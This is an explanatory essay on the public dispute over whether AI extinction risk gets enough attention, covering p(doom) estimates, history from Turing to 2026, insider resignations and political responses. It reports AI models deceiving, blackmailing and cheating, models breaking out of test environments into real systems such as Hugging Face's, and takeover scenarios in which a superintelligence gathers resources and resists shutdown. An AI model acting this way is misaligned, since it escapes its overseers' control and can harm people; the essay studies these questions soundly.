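# Is AI risk taken seriously enough? The dispute over neglect, alarm and dismissal

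## How AI risk became a public dispute

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence. The term covers existing harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and harms that have not yet happened, up to human extinction. For most of the history of computing, only a few scientists and philosophers discussed the worst of these in public. In September 2026 a young researcher resigned from Anthropic, a frontier developer (one of the companies that build the most capable general AI models), and within two days members of the United States Congress were talking about human extinction. Informed people disagree about whether society now takes AI risk seriously enough, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because "risk" and "seriously" each have several meanings.

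### Kinds of harm

Present harms come from systems already in use. Examples include a hiring program that marks down applicants from one ethnic group, a faked video of a real person, and a job that an employer hands to software. Misuse means deliberately using a capable system to harm other people. Axios' September 2026 news report *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists biological weapons, devastating cyberattacks and attacks that cripple critical infrastructure as examples.

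Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described two routes to it in an interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. On the slow route, office workers, governments and universities hand more and more of their work to machines, lose their own abilities and grow more dependent, until machines run the civilisation. On the fast route, powerful machines treat humans as a threat and destroy them. The fast route requires superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, though the slow route arguably does not. Much of the argument about loss of control is about whether alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend,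 will succeed in time.

Either misuse of AI or loss of control over it could lead to human extinction. Philosophers use a wider term, existential risk, to cover both extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Usage varies, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" only for extinction caused by AI in his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026).

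### What a stated 10% means

People who work on AI often express their fears as a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios collected several of these estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

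These figures are judgements, so a stated 10% expresses how confident the speaker is after weighing arguments, analogies and partial evidence. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires in a great many houses, but nobody has observed other civilisations building superintelligence. A forecaster who makes hundreds of forecasts can check whether the events to which she gave 10% happen about a tenth of the time. A forecast of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction could happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecast.

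The figures also don't show what conditions they depend on. Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. Another thinks it has only a 10% chance of arriving in that time but would certainly kill everyone. Both would report a 10% risk, yet they would disagree about nearly every practical question. When Russell told NDTV that company heads put the chance of extinction at anything from 10% to 50%, he meant the chance if they succeed in building superintelligence. Amodei's 25%, as worded, need not mean extinction. People often make the mistake of comparing these figures with Hinton's as if they all answered the same question.

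People can still reason with such numbers. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is only as reliable as the judgement that went into it. People outside the field tend to interpret the numbers differently. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane or a drug.

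### Five senses of "seriously"

People who say that society does or does not take AI risk seriously may have any of five things in mind:

- Attention: how much people hear, read and talk about the risk.
- Belief: whether they think the harm could happen, and how likely they think it is.
- Worry: how much the thought of it troubles them.
- Priority: how high they rank the issue among those that decide their votes or actions, which pollsters call salience.
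- Action: what governments, companies and individuals do about it, and what they give up in order to do it.

A society can act on a risk that causes little public worry and has low political priority. Few people worry about asteroids, and no national election has been decided by the issue. Yet in 2005 the United States Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects big enough to devastate a region, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to see whether the impact would shift its orbit. The usual complaint about AI is the reverse, that people talk a great deal about the risk but do little about it.

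### From Turing to Puerto Rico

In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science, said he expected machines to surpass human abilities soon after they could think, and that people should expect them to take over at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), explained in the journal *Science* how this might happen without malice. He wrote that a machine may act too fast for its users to intervene once it has started, so they should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. The difficulty of ensuring this is now called the alignment problem.

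I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them in designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

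His remark stayed roughly true for the rest of the century. A few writers took up the subject, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, but most academic AI researchers left it alone. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, reached a much larger audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a superintelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, held a meeting in Puerto Rico between AI researchers and people who feared what those researchers were building. The meeting led to a mildly worded open letter on research into safe and beneficial AI, and Musk gave $10 million to fund such research. Specialists could now work on the problem without embarrassment,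 but the general public had hardly heard of it.

### 2023: a letter, a laugh and a sentence

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, letting ordinary people try a capable AI system. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter. Its signatories, who numbered in the tens of thousands, asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies announced a pause in response.

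On 30 March a reporter at a White House briefing brought up Yudkowsky's prediction, in *Time* magazine, that everyone on Earth would die if AI development continued. People in the room laughed, and the press secretary remarked on the reporter's delivery. The scene has since often been cited as evidence of how people regarded AI risk at the time, although laughter at one briefing is weak evidence of anyone's considered opinion.

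Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who expect the worst have cited these endorsements from senior researchers to support their case ever since. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), for example, cites them and predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The statement itself makes a weaker claim, since it gives no probability and someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sincerely sign it.

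Insiders kept issuing warnings after that. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that the world was in peril. The Fortune editor Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million. "Doomer" is a usually hostile label for people who think AI catastrophe is likely. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

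### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities, mostly at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* makes clear, although some reports said three years. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

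NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces much of the thread. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His most widely repeated claim was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and confess their fear in private. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He doubted that the industry was on course to prevent a global race and thought that doing so might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

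Most of this is testimony about what other people believe, and it contains no new technical finding. Coxon did not allege a specific breach, and Mint reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what the pressure to win would lead to.

Coxon's thread might have ended up like Leike's and Sharma's if people still working at the laboratories had kept quiet. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the estimate was Hubinger's own and that Anthropic had no such official estimate. Two more Anthropic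 researchers backed Coxon's account, and one called it "broadly accurate".

Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030. Some commentators treated the two periods as the same. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), says Hubinger gave over 10% for "this decade". Both men feared a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But Coxon thought such a system was close, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

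Axios reported more than 110 million views in one article that week and 142 million in another, *Behind the Curtain*. The Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung later wrote of 171 million people in *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, and the Associated Press also referred to people reached in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The number of people must have been smaller than the number of views, because X can count several views from one reader. Even so, the post had more than twenty times the reach of Leike's.

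Better-known people had been saying much the same for three years, but Coxon's warning caught on partly because it was carefully prepared. Kleine Zeitung reports that Coxon had revised the text several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI researcher, passed it on to his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. The public had also become more receptive. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's had entered those of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reports a colleague's view that the Hugging Face attack gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Polls also showed growing opposition to data centres, and many Americans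 feared for their jobs. Lichtenberg observes that there had been no such backlash to support Hinton's warning when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely.

Lichtenberg also has a less flattering explanation. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count is good evidence only of attention. An outsider can learn more from Hubinger's reply because it shows what a well-placed researcher believes, although that doesn't make him right.

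Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and a vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a blind race to build a "death machine". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and introduced one with Representative Greg Casar by the end of the month. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to pace its work.

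Others were unmoved by the warnings. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The journalist Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, saw a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. In October, Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) repeated the charge that such warnings are marketing.

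### October and November 2026

The argument continued after the news coverage faded. In the summer, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and in September he set up an institute for it. Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel and explained in October that he had done so because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Until recently, he had worried more about climate change. His case shows that a person can act on a risk without much settled belief or worry, because the stakes are high and few people have thought it through.

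At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that autumn, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board in September, went much further than Hubinger. He told the audience that an accident caused by AI was the most likely cause of death for most of them, and that there was a high risk of AI taking control within three years. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed his remarks from Business Insider in *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The article also reported that Hinton did not think Hubinger's 10% estimate unreasonable. It said that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term.

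On Sunday 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement. An Anthropic employee had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. Nobody had checked the proof when Newsweek's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported Wang's post. The warning carried weight because it came from Meta, which Russell told NDTV had long resisted the idea that superintelligence could lead to extinction. Wang also defended Meta's record, and TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him on the company's decision to delay its Muse model for months.

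The day before Wang's post, demonstrators in London held a March Against AI Extinction. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, collects reactions to the post, which still differed widely. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development without waiting for 2027. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's essay but noted that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or invite government involvement. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger was the "technofascists" who control the software.

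### Four views and two claims

There are four main views in the public dispute over AI risk. Some people, including Ansari and Fithian, think the discussion is still too slow and treats the dangers too lightly. Others think the neglect is over, now that company heads and senators of both parties speak openly about catastrophe. A third group, including Marcus and Tenbarge, considers the extinction warnings exaggerated. A fourth group thinks the debate focuses on the wrong harms, and that surveillance, lost work and concentrated power deserve the attention that extinction gets. Some people hold more than one of these views, such as Prescod-Weinstein, who rejects superintelligence and fears its owners.

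Those who find the discussion of AI risk too slow or too light make two separate claims. The first is that concern about the risks grows more slowly than the technology. The second is that public debate took the risks more seriously in 2023 and 2024 than it did afterwards. The first can be true even in a year when concern doubles, if AI advances faster still, but the second requires concern to have fallen. If seriousness means attention, the response to Coxon's post is strong evidence against a decline that lasted into the autumn of 2026. It doesn't show whether there was a decline in 2025, or whether governments did less after 2024 than before. The first claim could be true whether or not concern fell.

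## The case that the discussion is too slow and too light

The claim that concern lags behind the technology is older than the claim that concern has fallen since 2024. The older claim depends on an argument about timing.

### Why concern would have to come early

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems can do more harm as they become more capable.
2. They are becoming more capable fast.
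3. Safeguards such as laws, treaties and technical methods of control take years to prepare.
4. Few people prepare safeguards before they are concerned.
5. Therefore concern has to arrive well before the danger does.

The pace claim adds that it hasn't.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei responds to people who deny that more capable AI systems must be more dangerous. He describes their view as being that AI will simply do what its makers train it to do, and that we don't fear a robot vacuum cleaner will start murdering people because such an impulse has nowhere to come from. He believes the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds this view. Amodei replies that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, and that training a model is more like growing something than building it.

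The speed of progress is easier to document. Amodei writes that AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, and that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to it. He adds that AI already speeds up the building of its successors.

People who disagree about extinction can agree that defences take time to build. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expects AI to give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years, because automated tools find weaknesses faster than security systems can adapt. His view appears in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of WIRED's interviews with a panel of experts. Politicians tend to cite social media as the precedent for inaction. Fortune (2025) quotes Senator Mark Warner, speaking about lost jobs, as saying that "we never did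 anything on social media" and that we would regret the same response to AI.

Even if concern has to come before safeguards, a small number of concerned people in the right positions may be enough. Congress ordered the search for dangerous asteroids when few voters worried about them. The complaint that the discussion is too slow therefore applies more strongly to legislators and company heads than to the general public.

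### A two-year law and a four-month doubling

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Amodei reports that METR had put Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, at about four hours. Suppose that this length doubles every four months and that a law takes two years to get from first draft to enforcement. The length would double six times in those two years, a 64-fold increase. Legislators who began with a four-hour system in mind would end up regulating one that could do 256-hour tasks, each equal to more than six working weeks.

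The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and the trend could also stop. If the length doubled every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold in two years, to roughly one working week.

Even if the trend continues, AI wouldn't necessarily become 64 times as dangerous. A system that can do six weeks of bookkeeping on its own is no more lethal than one that can do half a day of it, while a model could do great harm in a few minutes by giving a terrorist a missing instruction. The danger depends on the kind of task, who has access, how good the defences are and whether the system pursues what its users intend. Longer tasks matter for loss of control, since people have fewer chances to notice and correct a mistake when a system works unsupervised for weeks. But METR's measure only requires a model to succeed half the time, and a plan with many steps would rarely work if each step failed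 that often.

Legislators can also write laws that age well. A law requiring developers to test every new model before release would still apply after six doublings, although the tests would need updating. The doubling example is a better argument against rules that describe today's systems than against legislation in general.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote an article with Stuart Russell in The Independent, under a headline ending with the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" They imagined that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here" and leave the lights on, they wrote, but this was more or less how it was treating AI. They argued that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls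 it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

The comparison makes clear why decades of notice are a reason to start preparing. But it assumes much of what sceptics dispute, because a message from aliens would establish that they exist, are superior and are on their way. Nobody had comparable evidence about superintelligence in 2014. People also build AI themselves, so they can influence it as well as prepare for it.

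Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, put the case in its most extreme form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence could kill people without hating them. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put up a skyscraper on the site of an ant heap. The ants die because nobody takes them into account, not because the builders want to kill them.

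Soares prefers an aeroplane analogy. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he imagined engineers warning that a plane has no landing gear. Its builders admit this but plan to make the landing gear during the flight, and they put their chance of success at 80%. He said nobody would board. The remaining 20% is about the chance of catastrophe that some leading AI figures give, so Soares is using their own estimates to argue against them. The analogy leaves out that, with AI, people who refuse to board would die in the crash too. It also assumes that the landing gear is missing, whereas many AI researchers would say that they have part of it and are testing the rest.

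In August 2025 Soares said "We've run out of time" to develop adequate technical safeguards (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). If he is right, working faster on safeguards won't be enough, so he wants the United States, China and other countries to gain time by jointly stopping the development of superintelligence. He argued for this on a podcast of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. Tegmark told Wong that AI companies "still have no plan" to prevent a loss of control. In September 2026 Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which supports Tegmark's claim for at least one company.

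Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to slow the development of the most advanced systems for less drastic reasons. He wants society to have time to prepare its defences. Mediafax reports that, on the same WIRED panel as Kapoor, he described both the race between the United States and China and the race between companies as struggles for dominance. Most of the panel thought that safeguards were failing to keep up with the technology, although they disagreed about where AI was heading. A person can share that concern about safeguards without believing that AI will cause human extinction. Another panellist, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, said that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, and she was more afraid of unreliable AI in the operation of nuclear systems.

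Geoffrey Hinton has set the shortest deadline. A week after Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders held a closed briefing for senators from both parties. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Sanders had invited Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Asked how long legislators had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relays an NBC News report, places this exchange inside the briefing, while Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that Hinton gave his warning on the way out. Hinton said that researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and that many now expect it in a few. He also told reporters that AI was already designing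 better AI and would get out of control "unless we do something".

A few months before the warning, Fortune (2026) reported that Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction covers the next 30 years. The two statements are compatible if the year in the warning is the deadline for putting safeguards in place, after which AI becomes harder to control. Some readers instead took it as a prediction of when disaster would strike. If it is a deadline, the warning is hard to check, because Hinton could still be right that legislators missed their chance even if nothing terrible has happened by the end of 2027.

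### Acting on thin evidence

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that about a hundred experts wrote with the support of some thirty governments. The report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem policymakers face with a fast-moving technology. Governments that act early have to rely on thin evidence, and their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before their defences, or it may be too late to prevent it.

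Most regulators face a milder version of this problem. A drug company can test a new medicine on a few hundred volunteers and learn its side effects before millions take it. No comparable trial exists for a superintelligence that escapes human control, because the conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face attack provide some evidence, but people can reasonably disagree about how much they reveal about far more capable systems.

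In January 2026 Amodei favoured limited laws that would require developers to disclose what they find out about their models. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger measures would become necessary later, but wanted them to wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He was cautious partly because Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety rules that it was easy to draw lines that seemed important beforehand but looked silly afterwards.

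Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review on his blog, that people wrongly relax about biological weapons a little more each time nothing happens, and find out only afterwards whether things had gone too far. A few biological attacks could do far more damage than all the others combined, so the first successful one might be a global pandemic. He also quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay under review, who accuses the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thinks companies ought to show that their projects won't destroy the world, but that they instead demand definitive proof that the projects will do so before they change course.

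The two sides disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing, so neither can settle the dispute by pointing to it. The answer should depend on the measure. A government that orders companies to report their test results can easily repeal the order, and it learns something in the meantime. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be a far bigger mistake if the fears proved groundless, but countries would be unlikely to agree on one quickly if they waited until the fears were confirmed. The dilemma is therefore much less serious for disclosure rules than for the halt that Soares wants.

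In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on, but by September he was asking the industry to pace its work.

### "The pendulum has swung"

Amodei's January essay is also the best-known statement of the claim that concern about AI risk has declined. He places "the peak of worries about AI risk" in 2023 and 2024 and writes that "the pendulum has swung" since then, so that AI's opportunities rather than its risks drive many political decisions. He calls this unfortunate because he thinks we are "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". If he is right, concern fell while the danger rose, which is worse than concern growing too slowly.

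The retreat he describes is mainly among politicians. In a footnote he says that the public does seem very concerned about AI, though partly about the wrong things, such as water use, and that its concern had not yet changed policy. Others who claim there has been a retreat also cite policy reversals, such as President Trump's revocation of the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025.

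Two months later, a podcast host made the broader claim that people had stopped talking about the danger. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he interviewed Soares and recalled the pause letter, the draft laws and the famous scientists who had toured the world warning of extinction. "And then: we moved on," he wrote in his introduction. People began to use AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. On this account, they became less afraid of AI because it was now a familiar and useful part of their lives.

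The host was giving only an impression. People hadn't all stopped talking, since Soares and Yudkowsky had published a widely discussed book only months before. But others close to the subject had a similar impression. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who interviewed Hinton, Bengio and Russell for MIT Technology Review, calls it "a weird time to be an AI doomer" in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. In April 2026 Sanders complained of "no serious discussion" in the Senate of the extinction threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). At the same event the AI researcher David Krueger spoke of an "acute crisis" after three years of warnings with little response from governments. His complaint is better evidence that governments are moving too slowly than that they have retreated, since by his account they had done little to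 begin with.

### Who provoked the backlash?

Amodei blamed the swing partly on people who shared his fears. He named nobody, but his impression was that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that reminded people of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable and would leave the issue polarised and gridlocked.

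Mowshowitz calls this account false and unhelpful. He thinks powerful economic interests organised most of the backlash, and singles out the investor Marc Andreessen, who has compared AI to the Philosopher's Stone. He attributes some of it to the passage of time, because people took still being alive as a sign that the warnings had been overblown. He thinks Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur to lower the status of anyone more worried than himself. He also finds it ironic that the head of a company called Anthropic, who opens his essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, complains about religion and science fiction.

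Mowshowitz has a more substantial complaint about how Amodei presents the pessimists' argument. Amodei writes that they assume an AI system single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal, whereas real models have a jumble of humanlike motives. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's answer that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would find resources and power as useful as one that wanted only paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. Yudkowsky's answer addresses the charge about single goals, but not Amodei's wider doubt about whether anyone can predict the behaviour of trained systems from first principles.

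Mowshowitz concedes that his own side made mistakes. He already considered the 2023 pause letter a mistake when it came out, and he thought several proposed laws would have applied to models that were too small. But he believes most people who gave warnings were too restrained. He objects that Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" instead of saying that AI might take over and everyone might die, because the milder phrase makes the warning easier to ignore for readers who would rather not listen.

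Neither man offers much evidence about what caused the backlash, and both explanations could be partly true. The events of September 2026 are a rough test of the idea that blunt language drives people away. Coxon and Hubinger were very blunt, and dozens of members of Congress responded by calling for urgent action. However, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat on a House committee who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The Hugging Face attack had also made the public more willing to listen, so the same words might well have failed in 2024.

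### What September 2026 did to the two claims

The reaction in Congress went beyond worried remarks, which counts against a lasting retreat. According to Solender, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan special committee. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation* on 14 September, advised being afraid and regulating aggressively. A milder version of the retreat claim is still plausible, in which interest fell in 2025 and early 2026 and then recovered. Amodei's pendulum metaphor allows for such a recovery.

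The claim that AI is advancing faster than concern about it held up well if "concern" means action, but not if it means attention, which grew faster that month than any plausible measure of AI progress. Solender found that Congress had only "concepts of a plan". The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority. Common Dreams quotes the journalist Eric Michael Garcia, who was aghast that Congress had held "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens security, privacy and jobs. The new Congress would first meet in January 2027, about a third of the way through Hinton's year. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have doubled by then.

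The attention that AI risk did get was uneven. In November, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) described a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx. Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction and activists who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. That audience was hardly typical, since Marx regards apocalypse scenarios as a storyline that promotes AI products. But Wennerberg also thinks that the people giving the warnings communicate badly. He writes that Hubinger mentioned the possible end of humanity as if it were a fun fact about his colleagues. He also complains that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who had just estimated a perhaps 20% chance that misaligned AI would kill or enslave his readers or otherwise upend their lives within a year, buried the danger under dry qualifications.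 Amodei's advice to sound sober would address the lack of gravity Wennerberg sees in Hubinger, but not the excessive caution he sees in Shlegeris.

### Could concern ever be fast enough?

A sceptic can object that people could call the discussion "too slow" at any level of concern. Hawking and his co-authors found the world complacent in 2014, when hardly anyone was discussing the subject, and Hinton was still calling for urgency in 2026, when senators were discussing it often. If no amount of concern would satisfy the people who complain, their complaint is not evidence that the discussion is too slow.

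The complaint has in fact changed. In 2014 it was about a lack of research, while by 2026 Sanders and Krueger were complaining about a lack of government action. But the objection does show that calling the discussion too slow requires a standard, and the argument about lead time supplies one. Concern has come too late if a safeguard will take longer to get working than the time left before people need it. Hinton puts the time left at about a year, so on his estimate a law that takes two years is already too late. Somebody who expects no dangerous system before 2050 has more than twenty years and could fairly describe the autumn of 2026 as early.

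Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, so people also have to decide how small a chance of an early arrival is worth preparing for. Amodei thought in January that AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields might be only one or two years away. Mowshowitz gave less than a 10% chance of it by the end of 2027, yet he asked for stronger measures than Amodei did, because he wanted to prepare for the early date even though he didn't expect it.

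Some versions of the claim that governments are moving too slowly are easier to check than others. Soares has named a safeguard, an international halt, and anyone can check whether governments have agreed to one. The speakers at Sanders's April event warned, in Broadband Breakfast's summary, that governments had failed to respond with "appropriate urgency". That warning can't be tested until someone specifies which safeguard is missing and by when people will need it.

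## The case that the neglect is over

At the start of 2023 no government had a specialist team testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, and no law required developers to explain how they would prevent a catastrophe. By the end of 2026 Britain and the United States had such teams, and California and the European Union had such laws. The strongest case that the neglect is over rests on this change, and is compatible with the danger being as great as ever. On this view, a problem is neglected when hardly anyone with power works on it, which is no longer true of AI risk now that a president has signed an agreement about it and companies have interrupted training runs because of it.

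The response also came quickly by historical standards. The United States passed its first federal law on aviation safety in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers flew. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb exploded. California passed a law on catastrophic AI risk less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before any catastrophe had occurred. The delay is more than 70 years if counted from Turing's talk in 1951, and a law passed quickly can still be weak.

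### Bostrom and the fear of overshooting

Specialists seldom claim outright that society now worries enough about AI. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, has come closer than most. In November 2023 he told the British magazine UnHerd that public discussion had shifted "radically" within six to twelve months. Before that, he said, most people had thought of the subject as science fiction, and senior policymakers had ignored it. He attributed the change mostly to the technology, because people had seen how much it improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2026, Raskin's *Interview with Tech Philosopher Nick Bostrom* quoted him as saying that such questions now get "a lot more attention".

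Bostrom told UnHerd that society still needed to be somewhat more concerned about AI. But he had begun to worry that people, who "like to move in herds", would become too concerned. AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, and a permanent ban might follow. He thought this was unlikely but would be tragic, since he believes every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence.

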